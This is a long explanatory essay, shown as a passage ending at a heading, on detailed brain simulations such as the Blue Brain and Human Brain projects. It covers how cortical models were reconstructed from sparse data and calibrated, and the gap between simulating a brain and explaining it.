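# Detailed Brain Simulations and the Gap Between Simulating and Explaining

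## What brain simulation is and what it was meant to explain

Brain simulation uses a computer to calculate how the nerve cells in all or part of a brain behave over time. Researchers write equations for the cells and their connections, choose a starting state, and have the computer calculate what follows. Simulation was central to two large European research programmes, the Blue Brain Project, which ran in Switzerland from 2005 to 2024, and the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. Their founders hoped that a model with the parts and activity of real brain tissue would also show how that tissue works.

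### Neurons, spikes and columns

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of fine branches (the dendrites) that receives signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that passes them on. Its outer membrane has a voltage across it and contains ion channels, proteins with a pore that lets charged atoms such as sodium or potassium through. Many ion channels open or close as the voltage changes. When incoming signals raise the voltage far enough, sodium channels open, sodium flows in and the voltage jumps. Within about a millisecond these channels shut, potassium flows out and the voltage falls back. This brief pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon to a synapse, a junction with another neuron, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the other neuron's voltage. A neuron can have thousands of synapses,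 so whether it fires a spike depends on many small voltage changes, and on where and when they occur.

The cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and most of it has six layers. A cortical column is a small cylinder of cortex that runs through all of them. In his 2012 Scientific American essay *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded Blue Brain and proposed the Human Brain Project, put a column at about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres deep, with a few tens of thousands of cells. He likened the column to the processor in a laptop and said that evolution repeated it until the skull was full. This is a claim about what columns do as well as how they look. A clear example is the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch, where each column deals mainly with one whisker.

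A human brain has some 89 billion neurons, and that number is the first obstacle to explaining how it works. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), in *The scientific case for brain simulations*, judged that neuroscientists understand fairly well how a single neuron works but poorly how networks of neurons behave. All ten researchers took part in the Human Brain Project and so had an interest in promoting simulation as the remedy, but their example supports their judgment. Around 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges of one particular orientation. Sixty years later, there was still no well-established model of how the neurons there work together to produce this selectivity.

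### Running a model forward in time

Einevoll and colleagues distinguish three words that people often mix up. The model is the set of equations with a value for every parameter, the simulator is the software that can execute it, and a simulation is one such execution. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the founding example in 1952, a model of the spike in the giant axon of the squid. Their formula for the sodium current, in the notation of *Excitatory/Inhibitory balance in autism spectrum disorders* (2025), is

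I_Na = g_Na · m³ · h · (V − E_Na)

Here V is the membrane voltage, g_Na is the conductance of the membrane with all its sodium channels open, and E_Na is the voltage at which the net flow of sodium would stop. The quantities m and h lie between 0 and 1, with m rising as the channels open and h falling as they shut down again. Both change at rates that depend on V. The voltage determines the state of the channels, the channels determine the current, and the current changes the voltage.

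To run the model forward, a computer takes the present values of V, m, h and the rest, calculates how fast each is changing, and updates each one over a short time step (new V = old V + length of step × rate of change). It then repeats the process from the new values. With a step of, say, 0.025 milliseconds, simulating one second of activity takes 40,000 steps. Hodgkin and Huxley did this on a hand-operated calculating machine because Cambridge's new computer was out of service for six months in 1951, as Einevoll and colleagues recount. A spike isn't written into their equations, but solving them produces one, and its speed and shape matched those of the real one.

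Weather forecasters work in the same way, and Einevoll and colleagues treat forecasting as the example to follow. But forecasters have a clearer target, since they know their program has to predict temperature, rain and wind at given places. A brain modeller has to decide whether to aim for the exact timing of every spike, each neuron's average firing rate or only the average of a whole population, and Einevoll and colleagues concede that nobody can fully settle the choice at present. The data are also harder to get, since a network model needs the strengths of its synapses, among much else, and nobody has measured most of these.

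Once a simulation runs, the researcher has access to all of it. She can read the voltage of any branch of a neuron at any instant, or remove one type of ion channel and repeat the run with everything else unchanged. Experiments on a simulation instead of living tissue are called in silico experiments.

### Three kinds of brain model

In a detailed model, every neuron has a branched shape and simulated ion channels. The modeller divides the branches into short compartments, gives each compartment its own voltage and channels, and applies Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations to all of them. As a result, it matters which branch a synapse is on. Blue Brain used models of this kind.

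A point-neuron model reduces each neuron to a single unit without shape. A common version, the integrate-and-fire neuron, needs only one equation:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

The input current I drives the voltage V up, while a leak draws it back towards the resting value V_rest; R is the membrane resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. The modeller therefore writes the spike in as a rule, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley derived it from the channels. This simplification may lose less than it seems to. Einevoll and colleagues cite work in which point neurons closely reproduced the spikes that real neurons fired in response to injected current, and they warn that more biological detail does not by itself make a model more realistic. Point neurons also have far fewer parameters to fit, and the same computer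 can simulate many more neurons this way.

A mean-field model uses a few differential equations to describe the average activity of a population of hundreds or thousands of neurons, without representing single cells. The reason is practical. According to *Multiscale modeling of neuronal dynamics in hippocampus CA1* (2024), detailed models need so much computing power that they cover only local circuits or single regions, and a whole-brain model with single-cell resolution is still far out of reach. Physicists have long done something similar with gases, whose pressure and temperature they can derive from the motion of the molecules without following any one of them. Einevoll and colleagues draw that parallel but point out its limit. Swapping one gas molecule for another doesn't change the gas, whereas a change in a DNA molecule can alter a brain dramatically, as in Huntington's disease. Averaging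 is safe where individual differences cancel out, but modellers seldom know in advance where in the brain that happens.

*Brain Modeling ToolKit* (2020), which presents software from the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, offers the same three levels as the Human Brain Project. Einevoll and colleagues think the choice of level depends on the question a researcher wants to answer. But according to Waldrop's 2012 news report for *Nature*, *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, Markram argued that if a modeller abstracts the biological detail away, there is no way to be sure that the model's behaviour has anything to do with how the brain works.

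### The two projects and their aims

Markram was already known for his recordings from living neurons when he came to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2002. According to Waldrop, he had by then concluded that he could keep making single discoveries for another 25 or 30 years and still not know how the brain works. Every experiment rests on some model, even if it is unstated. Markram wanted to write all these models into a computer and make them work together, to expose the gaps and contradictions between them. EPFL installed an IBM supercomputer, and he launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005. *The Blue Brain Project* (2007), an early conference poster, describes an attempt to reverse-engineer the column of the neocortex, to explore how it functions and to give neuroscientists and medical researchers a tool. The goal later grew to the whole mouse brain. Markram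 led the project until it closed at the end of 2024, according to EPFL's official web page, *Blue Brain Project*.

Blue Brain took a new approach by starting from the parts and letting the functions emerge. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019) recounts that earlier modellers had mostly picked a function or a disorder and built a model to reproduce it. Roger Traub and colleagues, for instance, had connected 3,560 neurons into a model that produced sleep rhythms and epileptic bursts, but it lacked many cell types and could not account for other kinds of network behaviour.

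The Human Brain Project applied the approach to the human brain. Markram co-ordinated it at first, as Horizon 2020 Projects' *Thinking of the future* notes, and between October 2013 and 2023 it involved more than 500 researchers in 19 countries. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the European Commission, quotes the original proposal, in which the project promised a shared computing infrastructure and hoped "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Markram had written in his Scientific American essay that a running model would bring the scattered results of neuroscience into one framework. It would also use rules about how brains are built to predict facts that nobody had measured, which would show experimenters which measurements were worth making. Researchers could also knock out a virtual gene and follow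 the consequences from proteins to cells to circuits, to look for the mechanism of a disease. At a meeting in Bern that Waldrop covered, Markram said that the models would be used to explore how neural circuits give rise to behaviour and cognition.

It was never quite clear how many animal experiments simulation would replace. In a 2009 talk at the TED conference, Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and one reason he gave for building it was that experiments on animals could not go on forever. According to Waldrop, Markram said in Bern that he had never claimed the Human Brain Project would replace animal experiments, and that simulation would help scientists choose the most valuable ones. A model that replaced some experiments and guided the choice of others would fit both statements.

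The aims shifted over time. By 2019, Einevoll and colleagues described the Human Brain Project's goal less as modelling particular brain areas than as building general-purpose simulators that other scientists could use to test their own hypotheses. They explicitly rejected the idea that collecting data and putting them into a large simulator would be enough to understand the brain. In *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), Frégnac, a critic of both projects, describes a gradual retreat from explaining the mechanisms of the mind towards building databases and atlases.

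### Reproducing, predicting, controlling and explaining

The founders hoped for several different things, and a model can deliver one without the others. For example, a plumber might build an exact copy of the plumbing in an old house where the shower turns scalding whenever somebody flushes the toilet. The copy reproduces the behaviour. If she opens the garden tap in the copy and finds that this also heats the shower, she can predict that the same will happen in the house, even if nobody has seen it there. By trying other taps, she may discover that a trickle of hot water at the basin keeps the shower bearable, which gives her a way to control it. She can do all this without knowing why the shower heats up. The explanation is that the toilet and the shower share a narrow cold pipe, so a flush lowers the cold water pressure and leaves the shower with a higher proportion of hot water. Someone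 who understands this can tell, without using the copy, that a wider cold pipe would fix the problem and a bigger boiler would not.

An explanation here means an account of why a system behaves as it does that a person can follow and use to work out what would happen if someone changed the system. Philosophers have more exacting theories, but this definition is enough to distinguish an explanation from a simulated copy of the system. The copy can also answer "what if" questions, but only one at a time and only for someone who runs it.

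Scientists have often been able to predict or control something without being able to explain it. Einevoll and colleagues recall that Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and the planets on circles within circles, predicted planetary positions well enough for navigators to use it for more than 1,500 years, but explained little about what moves a planet. Newton supplied a mechanism, and the same few assumptions about force and motion also explained falling apples and the tides. In medicine, treatments are often used without an explanation of how they work. Markram complained in his TED talk that the drugs for mental disorders are largely empirical, meaning that doctors prescribe them because they seem to work.

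Einevoll and colleagues compare the simulator to calculus, which Newton used to work out what his hypotheses implied, and the model, with all its parameters, to the hypotheses themselves. But Newton's hypotheses fit on two lines, and a person can reason with them. A detailed model of a column has tens of thousands of neurons and many millions of synapses, and nobody could hold it in mind even if its activity matched the living tissue perfectly. Two of the founders' hopes, predicting unmeasured facts and performing virtual knockouts, require only a model that behaves correctly, but learning how cognition arises also requires an explanation.

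Waldrop reports that Markram's critics in Bern argued the model could turn out so detailed that it would be no easier to understand than the real brain. It would, however, be far easier to experiment on. AAAS's *Building Electronic Brains for In Silico Neuroscience*, the abstract of a 2014 talk on the Human Brain Project, says the most important benefit of simulation is that it allows measurements and manipulations that are impossible in the laboratory. This raises the question of how much of a system researchers have explained once they can run it, record all of it and alter it at will. The same question applies to artificial neural networks whose connection strengths come from training on data, because their builders can already run, record and alter them exactly. Nobody wrote down the steps by which such a network arrives at its output, so anyone who wants to know them has to work them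 out from the numbers inside it.

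## How Blue Brain built a piece of cortex from sparse data

Most of the measurements Blue Brain needed to build a model of a piece of cortex did not exist. The team therefore relied on reconstruction, which meant collecting the measurements that did exist and using rules to fill in the rest, until every neuron and synapse in the model had a definite value. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015), published ten years after the project began, presented the first complete result, a detailed model of a small piece of cortex from a two-week-old rat. The tissue comes from the region that handles touch on the hind leg. The team chose this region because neuroscientists already had a lot of data on it and could fairly easily do new experiments there to check the model.

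A far larger model followed, published in final form in the journal eLife in January 2026. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes its cells and wiring. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its electrical behaviour. Both teams kept most of the 2015 method.

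### Shapes, numbers and positions

The neuron shapes came from thin slices of living rat brain. The team attached glass electrodes to more than 14,000 neurons, recorded their activity and filled them with dye. Only 2,052 took up the dye well enough for experts to classify them by the shape of their branches, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 shape types. For a few rare types they had no tracings, so they used tracings of the same type from a neighbouring layer. They left out two types from layer 6 because the dye had not shown the branches clearly enough.

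Even the traced shapes contain some guesswork. Cutting a slice 0.3 millimetres thick severs branches, so an algorithm regrew the missing ends. The team then made many variants of each neuron by slightly changing the angles and lengths of its branches.

Next they had to decide how many neurons to include. Earlier studies had reported 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, but even the highest figure was too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. So the team counted again in six rats and found about 108,700 per cubic millimetre. This is a modest example of what Markram had hoped for, since combining separate measurements in one model exposed a contradiction between them and showed which experiment would resolve it. The team also measured the thickness of each layer and found that 87% of the neurons were excitatory (they raise the voltage of the neurons they signal to) and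 13% were inhibitory (they lower it).

The share of each shape type is less certain because it comes from the 2,052 classified neurons, and some kinds of neuron may be easier to hit with an electrode or to stain. Markram and colleagues concede that they can't exclude this bias, but it could not affect the overall ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons, which they counted separately.

The team also had to decide how wide to make the model. In the whisker region of a rat's cortex, anatomists can see where one column ends and the next begins, but the hind-leg region has no such boundaries, so the column in this model is a convention for how much tissue to build. To set its width, the team placed neurons in wider and wider cylinders until extra neurons at the rim hardly raised the density of dendrites at the centre, which happened at a radius of 0.21 millimetres. With a cortex 2.08 millimetres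 thick, this gives a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres and, at the measured neuron density, about 31,000 neurons.

The team placed the cell bodies at random within each layer. For each position, an algorithm scored the available cell shapes of the right type by how well their branches would match the layers where such branches normally lie. It then picked one at random from the top 8%.

The team then validated the model against measurements they had not used to build it. They labelled the model neurons with seven marker proteins, based on which cell types tend to express the genes for them, and compared the number of labelled cells at each depth with counts from stained slices of real cortex. The correlation was 0.65. That would be hard to achieve if the cell numbers were badly wrong, but the model could still contain many smaller errors, and the team called it a first draft.

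### Electrical types and ion channels

Neurons of the same shape can fire in different ways. The team applied a standard set of current pulses to more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 electrical types. Some neurons fired steadily, for example, while others slowed down or stuttered. All excitatory neurons fell into one type. Combining shape and firing pattern gave 207 kinds of neuron, 194 of them inhibitory. The team estimated how common each inhibitory kind was from 511 neurons whose shape and firing pattern were both known, an average of fewer than three per kind.

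They then had to make the model neurons fire like the real ones. The voltage V of each compartment of a model neuron follows the membrane equation:

C · dV/dt = −Σ g · (V − E) + I

C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The sum is the total current through all the types of ion channel in the compartment. Each type has its own g and E, as in Hodgkin and Huxley's formula for sodium, except that g here includes only open channels. I is the current that arrives from neighbouring compartments, synapses or an electrode.

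The team used equations for 13 known classes of channel. Their recordings did not directly show how densely each class covers each part of a neuron, so they inferred the densities from the neuron's firing. They recorded features such as the height, width and frequency of its spikes, then used an optimisation algorithm to search for densities that reproduced them. Isbister and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with many random sets of densities, simulates the neuron with each set and scores the results. It keeps the best sets, mixes and slightly alters them to produce new ones, and repeats this over many generations.

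Nobody could do this separately for every neuron, so the team fitted the densities on one example, transferred them to other neurons of the same kind, and tested the resulting models with current pulses not used in the fitting. About 40% passed, leaving a pool of 121,231 neuron models. Isbister and colleagues report that in the later version, the fitted densities transferred to other neurons five times better.

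The models respond correctly to the held-back pulses, which weren't used to fit them. This doesn't establish that their channel densities match those of the real neurons, because a different mixture of channels might produce the same spikes. A mismatch may hardly matter for predicting when a neuron fires, but it would matter for an explanation based mainly on one particular channel.

The team separately checked how signals weaken along the dendrites. In the long dendrites that rise towards the surface, a signal from a synapse shrank to about 37% of its size over 174 micrometres in the model, compared with 273 micrometres in an earlier experiment. The team attributed the difference to age, because the experiment had used adult rats, whose dendrites are thicker. Model neurons with equally thick dendrites came close to the adult value. The team simulated the axon in much less detail, modelling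 only its first 60 micrometres and assuming that a spike then travels at 0.3 metres per second, so that it reaches a synapse 0.3 millimetres away after one millisecond.

### Wiring from touching branches

A synapse can form only where an axon comes very close to another neuron. Once all the neurons were in place, a program found about 638 million such contact points in the column. If every one were a synapse, almost every pair of neighbouring neurons would be connected. Far fewer pairs are connected in real cortex, so the team removed most of the contact points.

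The Blue Brain team began by deleting a fraction of the contact points at random. Then they deleted whole connections that had too few contacts, since two connected neurons usually share several synapses. Finally, they deleted more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements from real tissue. About one contact point in 17 survived, leaving 37 million synapses in 8 million connections, with each neuron connecting to 255 others on average. The team had measurements of the density of synapses along axons and, for some pairs of cell types, the number of synapses per connection. They inferred which neurons connect to each other from the neurons' shapes and positions.

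The 55 shape types allow 55 × 55 = 3,025 types of connection, and the algorithm predicted that 1,941 of them occur. In a companion paper, *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*, Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues (2015) estimated that experimenters had characterised only around 1% of these. The main paper gives no total for the measured types, but its data on synaptic strength fit this estimate, since the team had usable measurements for nine types and kept data on ten more for validation. So perhaps 20 types had been measured, and the other 1,900 or so were predictions. Markram and colleagues report that the algorithm reproduced the number and location of synapses for every type that anyone had studied. That is encouraging, but experimenters tend to study connections that are common and easy to find, and the algorithm may do worse on the rest.

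The team predicted 184 million synapses in the column, including those from axons that enter from elsewhere in the brain, and a parallel electron microscope study gave 182 million. This match calls for some caution because the team calculated the number of outside synapses by filling the free space on the dendrites at an assumed density of 1.1 per micrometre. The total therefore depends on the length of the dendrites and this density, and would have been the same if the neurons inside the column had been wired quite differently. The calculation also implies that only a fifth of the synapses come from neurons in the model, so most of the column's normal input is missing.

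Because many steps involve random choices, the team built the column 42 times. They made seven versions from the measurements of each of five rats and seven from the average measurements. The number of synapses varied by about 4 million across the versions based on individual rats, but only by about half a million across the seven based on the average. The random choices therefore mattered less than the differences between animals. This comparison can't reveal an error in the wiring rule, which was the same in all 42.

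Reimann and colleagues put the rule to a harder test when they compared the later model with MICrONS, a dataset of synapses in a piece of mouse cortex, mapped with electron microscopy. They looked at where four classes of inhibitory neuron place their synapses. One class prefers dendrites far from the cell body, and the model reproduced this without any change, so the shape of these neurons' axons seems enough to account for their targets. The rule failed for the other three classes. For instance, neurons that prefer the cell body and nearby dendrites matched the data only after the team deleted 97% of their contact points elsewhere. Touching branches can't fully explain where these three classes form synapses, and the neurons may use molecular signals to recognise their targets. The team published the model with and without this correction.

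### How a synapse weakens and recovers

The strength of a synapse can change from one spike to the next. Many synapses weaken when spikes follow each other quickly, because they use up transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal, faster than they can replace it. Others temporarily strengthen. Blue Brain described both effects with the Tsodyks–Markram model, which Markram had developed with Misha Tsodyks in the 1990s.

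The simplest version follows one quantity, the fraction R of the supply that is available when a spike arrives. The spike releases a fixed fraction U of whatever is there, so the response is proportional to U · R. The supply then recovers towards 1 with a time constant D. If the next spike comes after a time Δt, the fraction available is

R_next = 1 − [1 − R · (1 − U)] · e^(−Δt/D)

Suppose U is 0.5, D is 800 milliseconds and spikes arrive 100 milliseconds apart. The supply starts full, so the first response is 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, and half of the supply is left. Over the next 100 milliseconds the deficit shrinks to e^(−100/800), or about 88%, of its size, from 0.50 to 0.44. This leaves 0.56 of the supply available for the second spike, which produces a response of 0.28. By the third spike the supply has dropped to 0.36 and the response to 0.18. If the spikes continue, the response settles at about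 0.11, where each gap between spikes restores as much as the last spike used. This kind of synapse responds strongly to the start of a burst and weakly to the rest of it.

For synapses that strengthen, the released fraction itself has to change. It becomes a variable u, which takes the place of U in the equation for R. It starts at U, rises with every spike and falls back with a time constant F:

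u_next = U + u · (1 − U) · e^(−Δt/F)

One of the strengthening types in the 2015 model has a U of 0.09, a D of 138 ms and an F of 670 ms. With the same spikes as before, its responses are 0.09, 0.15 and 0.20. The most common excitatory type has values close to those in the first example, with a U of 0.5, a D of 671 ms and an F of 17 ms. Because F is so short, u returns almost to U before the next spike arrives. Release in the simulation is random, as it is in real synapses, and the equations give only the average. Isbister and colleagues refined this by letting a synapse release several packets of transmitter at once.

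The team used six such types, each with its own range of values from experiments, and followed rules to assign them to the 1,941 types of connection. Connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, always weaken with repeated use, while those from pyramidal cells to certain inhibitory neurons strengthen. Where the team had neither data nor a more specific rule, it assigned the most common of the six types.

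The strength of the synapses was harder to set. With the published conductances, the voltage changes in the model were too small. The team had already validated the neurons and the number of synapses, so they suspected the published values, which are hard to measure because an electrode at the cell body can't fully control the voltage in distant dendrites. They raised the conductances until the responses matched, by a factor of about three for excitatory connections and two for inhibitory ones. Adjusting free parameters until a model's activity falls in the wanted range is called calibration. Other researchers had found underestimates of similar size, which supports the decision. But the correction would also have hidden any error in the dendrites or in the number of synapses. For connection types without data, the team used averages over broad classes, such as excitatory to inhibitory. On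 the ten types they had kept for validation, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.6.

The 2015 model also left out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), blood vessels and direct electrical junctions between neurons. Its synapses did not undergo lasting changes, so it could not learn.

### From one column to eight regions

The 2026 model covers the parts of the rat's cortex that handle touch, except the whisker region. Isbister and colleagues say it is about 140 times the size of the 2015 column.

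| | 2015 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | one column, 0.29 mm³ | eight neighbouring regions |
| Neurons | about 31,000 | 4.2 million |
| Connections | about 8 million | about 4.6 billion |
| Synapses | about 37 million | 13.2 billion |
| Traced neuron shapes | 1,009 | 1,017 |
| Shape types | 55 | 60 |
| Kinds by shape and firing | 207 | 208 |

Reimann and colleagues' total of 14.2 billion synapses also includes those from outside the eight regions. The number of synapses per neuron rose from about 1,200 to 3,100. A neuron in the larger model has neighbours on nearly all sides and receives signals from other regions, whereas many neurons in the column sat near an edge with nothing beyond it.

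The number of traced neuron shapes hardly grew, however. Each traced neuron stood for about 31 neurons in the 2015 column and stands for more than 4,000 in the 2026 model, though many of these are slightly altered copies. The larger model includes new information about the shape of the cortex and its long-distance wiring, but very little about individual neurons.

Longer distances also required a new wiring method. When Reimann and colleagues compared the neurons from slices with 58 that experimenters had stained in the living animal, they found that the slices preserved the dendrites well but lost the axons beyond about one millimetre. Without those axons, the rule based on contact points fails at this range. The team therefore added a second algorithm that starts from measured connections between whole regions. It places enough synapses to match the total strength of each connection, distributes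 them over the layers in the observed proportions, and connects neighbouring neurons in one region to neighbouring places in another.

Most of the data for this second algorithm came from mice. Researchers at the Allen Institute had traced axons across the mouse brain, and Reimann and colleagues transferred the results to the rat. They also used adult data for a juvenile brain and data from one region for another. The inputs from the thalamus, a relay station for signals from the senses, are based on measurements from the whisker region, which the model doesn't include. Isbister and colleagues found no data on how the mix of electrical types differs between regions, so they used the same proportions everywhere.

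Javier DeFelipe, a senior author on the 2015 paper, later asked in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* what the simulation of a circuit means if the circuit is incomplete or combines data from different brain regions. He answered that the 2015 model had reproduced some findings from adult animals, other regions and even other species, which suggests that those findings depend on features that all such circuits share. If so, borrowing data does little harm to claims about cortex in general, but it is a much greater problem for claims about how one region differs from another, because it may have removed those differences from the model.

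### The reviewers' objections to the anatomy

eLife prints its reviewers' reports alongside the paper. The three reviewers of the anatomy admired the amount of data that Reimann and colleagues had brought together, but they had doubts about several of the rules.

The most serious of these concerned the wiring. One reviewer had asked for a comparison between the model's connection probabilities (the chance that a neuron of one type connects to a nearby neuron of another) and measured ones. The team added this comparison, using 124 published sources, and the reviewer found that the model disagreed with the data in about half of the cases. The reviewer called this concerning because the group had already based several other studies on the model, but also saw a positive side, since the algorithm worked for the other half.

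The printed replies to reviewers cover only the first round of reviews, so they don't address this count. The paper itself notes that the published values vary widely. For one connection in the upper layers they range from 0 to 88%, and restricting the comparison to rats or to animals of the right age still leaves ranges of more than 50 percentage points. The paper adds that most of the model's misses involve connections with only one or two sources. This weakens the objection somewhat, because a single study gives a poor estimate of the true value. The data still don't confirm the model's wiring, though they don't clearly refute it either. Where many studies exist, their range is often so wide that almost any wiring rule would fall inside it, and where few exist, the model often misses.

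The same reviewer had asked why the team didn't simply set the connection probabilities to the measured values. Reimann and colleagues argue in the paper that this would lose the small groups of neurons that, in real cortex, are more densely connected than chance would predict. A model that draws each connection independently from a table of probabilities doesn't reproduce such groups, whereas wiring based on the neurons' shapes does. The team had to choose between matching the connection probabilities for pairs of neurons and matching these larger patterns. A researcher who uses the model to study the effect of the patterns has good reason to accept their decision, but it is harder to defend to someone who wants to know how strongly one cell type drives another.

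Another reviewer objected to the model's geometry. The team had obtained the shape of the juvenile cortex by shrinking an adult atlas, although brains change shape as they grow. They had given every region the same relative layer depths. They had also matched the mouse brain to the rat brain with an affine map, which can only stretch, rotate, shear and shift, while brain-imaging researchers need more flexible methods even to match two human brains. The team accepted all three points. They replied that data on the layers were scarce, but cited one comparison in which the relative thickness of the top layer differed by 33% between the hind-leg and whisker regions. They declined to change the model, saying the paper had to describe the version that the follow-up studies had used, and left the improvements to future versions.

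Reimann and colleagues had found that the thickness and curvature of the cortex affect its wiring. A reviewer also wondered whether this was an artefact of the small stock of neuron shapes, because only a few of the traced neurons might fit into an unusually thin or thick stretch of cortex. The team checked and found a good variety of shapes nearly everywhere, but admitted that nobody knows how much variety is enough and left the final interpretation to the reader.

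Blue Brain had been closed for a year when the final version of the paper appeared, so the promised improvements depend on whoever takes up the model next. The researchers released the whole anatomical model after a reviewer complained that only about 5% of it was available. They also released all their software except the program that finds the points where axons and dendrites touch, which they withheld because of an unresolved copyright question with former partners.

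## How the model was made active and checked against living brains

When Isbister and colleagues first ran the 2026 model, it produced no activity. Cortical neurons fire mainly because other neurons excite them, and most of the neurons that would normally excite these lie outside the modelled regions. The team estimated that the missing synapses outnumber the model's own by about two to one. They ran most of their tests on a smaller part of the model, seven neighbouring columns with about 210,000 neurons, where the ratio is about seven to one. Both figures are rough. In 2015 the team estimated a ratio of about four to one for a single column, even though a single column should be missing more of its input than seven columns together.

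### Replacing the missing input

The 2015 team had dealt with the same problem by holding every neuron at a steady voltage close to its firing threshold. Isbister and colleagues instead injected a fluctuating excitatory conductance into the cell body of each neuron, to imitate the combined effect of thousands of distant synapses. This conductance, g, follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard description of a quantity that random shocks push away from its average and that keeps drifting back:

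dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D · χ(t)

Here g₀ is the average conductance, τ sets how quickly g returns to it, and χ(t) is white noise, a random signal whose value at one instant is unrelated to its value at the next. D sets the strength of the noise. It equals 2σ²/τ, where σ is the standard deviation of g. At each time step of length Δt, a computer can update the conductance like this:

new g = old g − (Δt/τ) · (old g − g₀) + σ · √(2Δt/τ) · (a random number from a bell curve)

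If g₀ is 10 units and σ is 4, for example, g is between 6 and 14 about two thirds of the time. The team set both values as percentages of each cell's resting conductance, because the same input affects a large neuron less than a small one.

Each neuron received independent noise, although real neurons share many of their inputs. A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* asked whether correlated inputs would put the model into a different state. The team had not tried this, but they expected that correlated inputs, spread over the dendrites as well as the cell body, would make the neurons' spontaneous activity more correlated.

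### Ten free parameters and three settings

When all neurons received the same input, some populations became very active while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in bursts. The team therefore adjusted the average input separately for nine populations. These were the excitatory and inhibitory neurons of each layer, with layers 2 and 3 counted as one. Layer 1 has only inhibitory neurons. The tenth free parameter is the ratio of σ to g₀, which is the same for all nine populations.

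The targets for this calibration were firing rates from the whisker region of anaesthetised rats. But electrodes placed outside the cells tend to pick up large and active neurons, so they overestimate the average rate. Isbister and colleagues cite rates of 0.8 to 1.5 spikes per second from such electrodes, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 from electrodes attached to single cells. Because nobody knows the exact size of this bias, they calibrated the model to ten fractions of the recorded rates, from 10% to 100%. They applied each fraction to all nine populations, which assumes the bias is the same in all of them.

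They repeated the calibration for different values of three settings:

| Setting | What it stands for | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium level | calcium outside the cells, which makes synapses release transmitter more reliably | 1.05 to 1.1 millimolar |
| Noise ratio | σ divided by g₀ | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Target firing rate | fraction of the recorded rates | 0.1 to 1.0 |

To find the nine input strengths, the team first disconnected the neurons from each other and measured how fast each population fired at different levels of input. They then reconnected the network and compared each population's firing rate alone, U, with its rate in the network, C. They fitted the curve C = α · e^(βU) + κ, used it to choose inputs that should bring the rates closer to the targets, and ran the network again. After five rounds of ten simulations, each covering 6.5 seconds, the rates were close enough to the targets.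 Of the 60 combinations of settings, only the one with the most calcium, the least noise and the highest target rate produced bursts across the whole network.

Some evidence suggests that the injected conductance stands in for the missing synapses. Populations that needed more of it were also missing more synapses, by the team's estimate, which the calibration had not used. Cell size may account for part of this match, because a neuron with long dendrites has room for more synapses and also needs more input to fire.

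### Parameters that stay fixed

The builders of a model with billions of synapses could make it produce almost any activity if they were free to adjust every synapse. Isbister and colleagues therefore followed a rule they call compartmentalization. Once they had set a parameter at one level, such as the strength of a synapse, they didn't change it to improve the results at a higher level, such as the firing rates of the network. They contrast this with the Allen Institute's model of the mouse visual cortex, whose builders adjusted the strengths of internal connections until the neurons fired at the recorded rates.

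The rule makes a failure of the network more informative, since nobody can hide it by strengthening a few synapses. The team reported two exceptions to the rule, both small for a model of this size. First, they had no data for the connection from the thalamus to the excitatory neurons of layer 5. They would normally have used the mean strength of two similar connections, but they used the larger of the two because of the firing rates they saw in a later step. Second, they altered the first segment of the axon in some neurons to cope with the large currents in an active network, then confirmed that these neurons still matched the single-cell recordings.

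### How well the synapses match

For the model's synapses, the average size of the voltage change that one neuron's firing causes in the next had a reported correlation of r = 0.99 with laboratory measurements across 27 types of connection. The correlation was 0.63 across ten types for how much this response varies from one spike to the next, and 0.92 across five types for the frequency of the tiny currents caused by spontaneous transmitter release.

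None of these three results is a true validation, however, because the team had fitted the model to the same measurements. For each type of connection with data, the team simulated 50 pairs of neurons 35 times each. They then adjusted the synapses' strength and the number of transmitter packets ready for release until the size and variability of the responses matched the laboratory values. They fitted the rate of spontaneous release in a similar way. Isbister and colleagues explain in their methods section that, because such data are scarce, they "reused for validation" all the sources that had determined the parameters. The correlations show how well the fitting worked. In some cases the fit reached its lower limit of a single packet, which may be why the variability matches less well than the size.

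The 2015 model's correlation of 0.6 on connections left out of the fitting is a better guide to the many types that nobody has measured, and it means the predictions accounted for only about a third of the variation. The newer model uses more data and may do better, but the 0.99 doesn't show that. Isbister and colleagues did use separate data to check the relative strength of thalamic inputs to different cell types, comparing them with an experiment that had activated thalamic fibres with light. Some inputs matched, but one to layer 6 seemed too strong and one to layer 5 too weak.

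### A flick of a whisker

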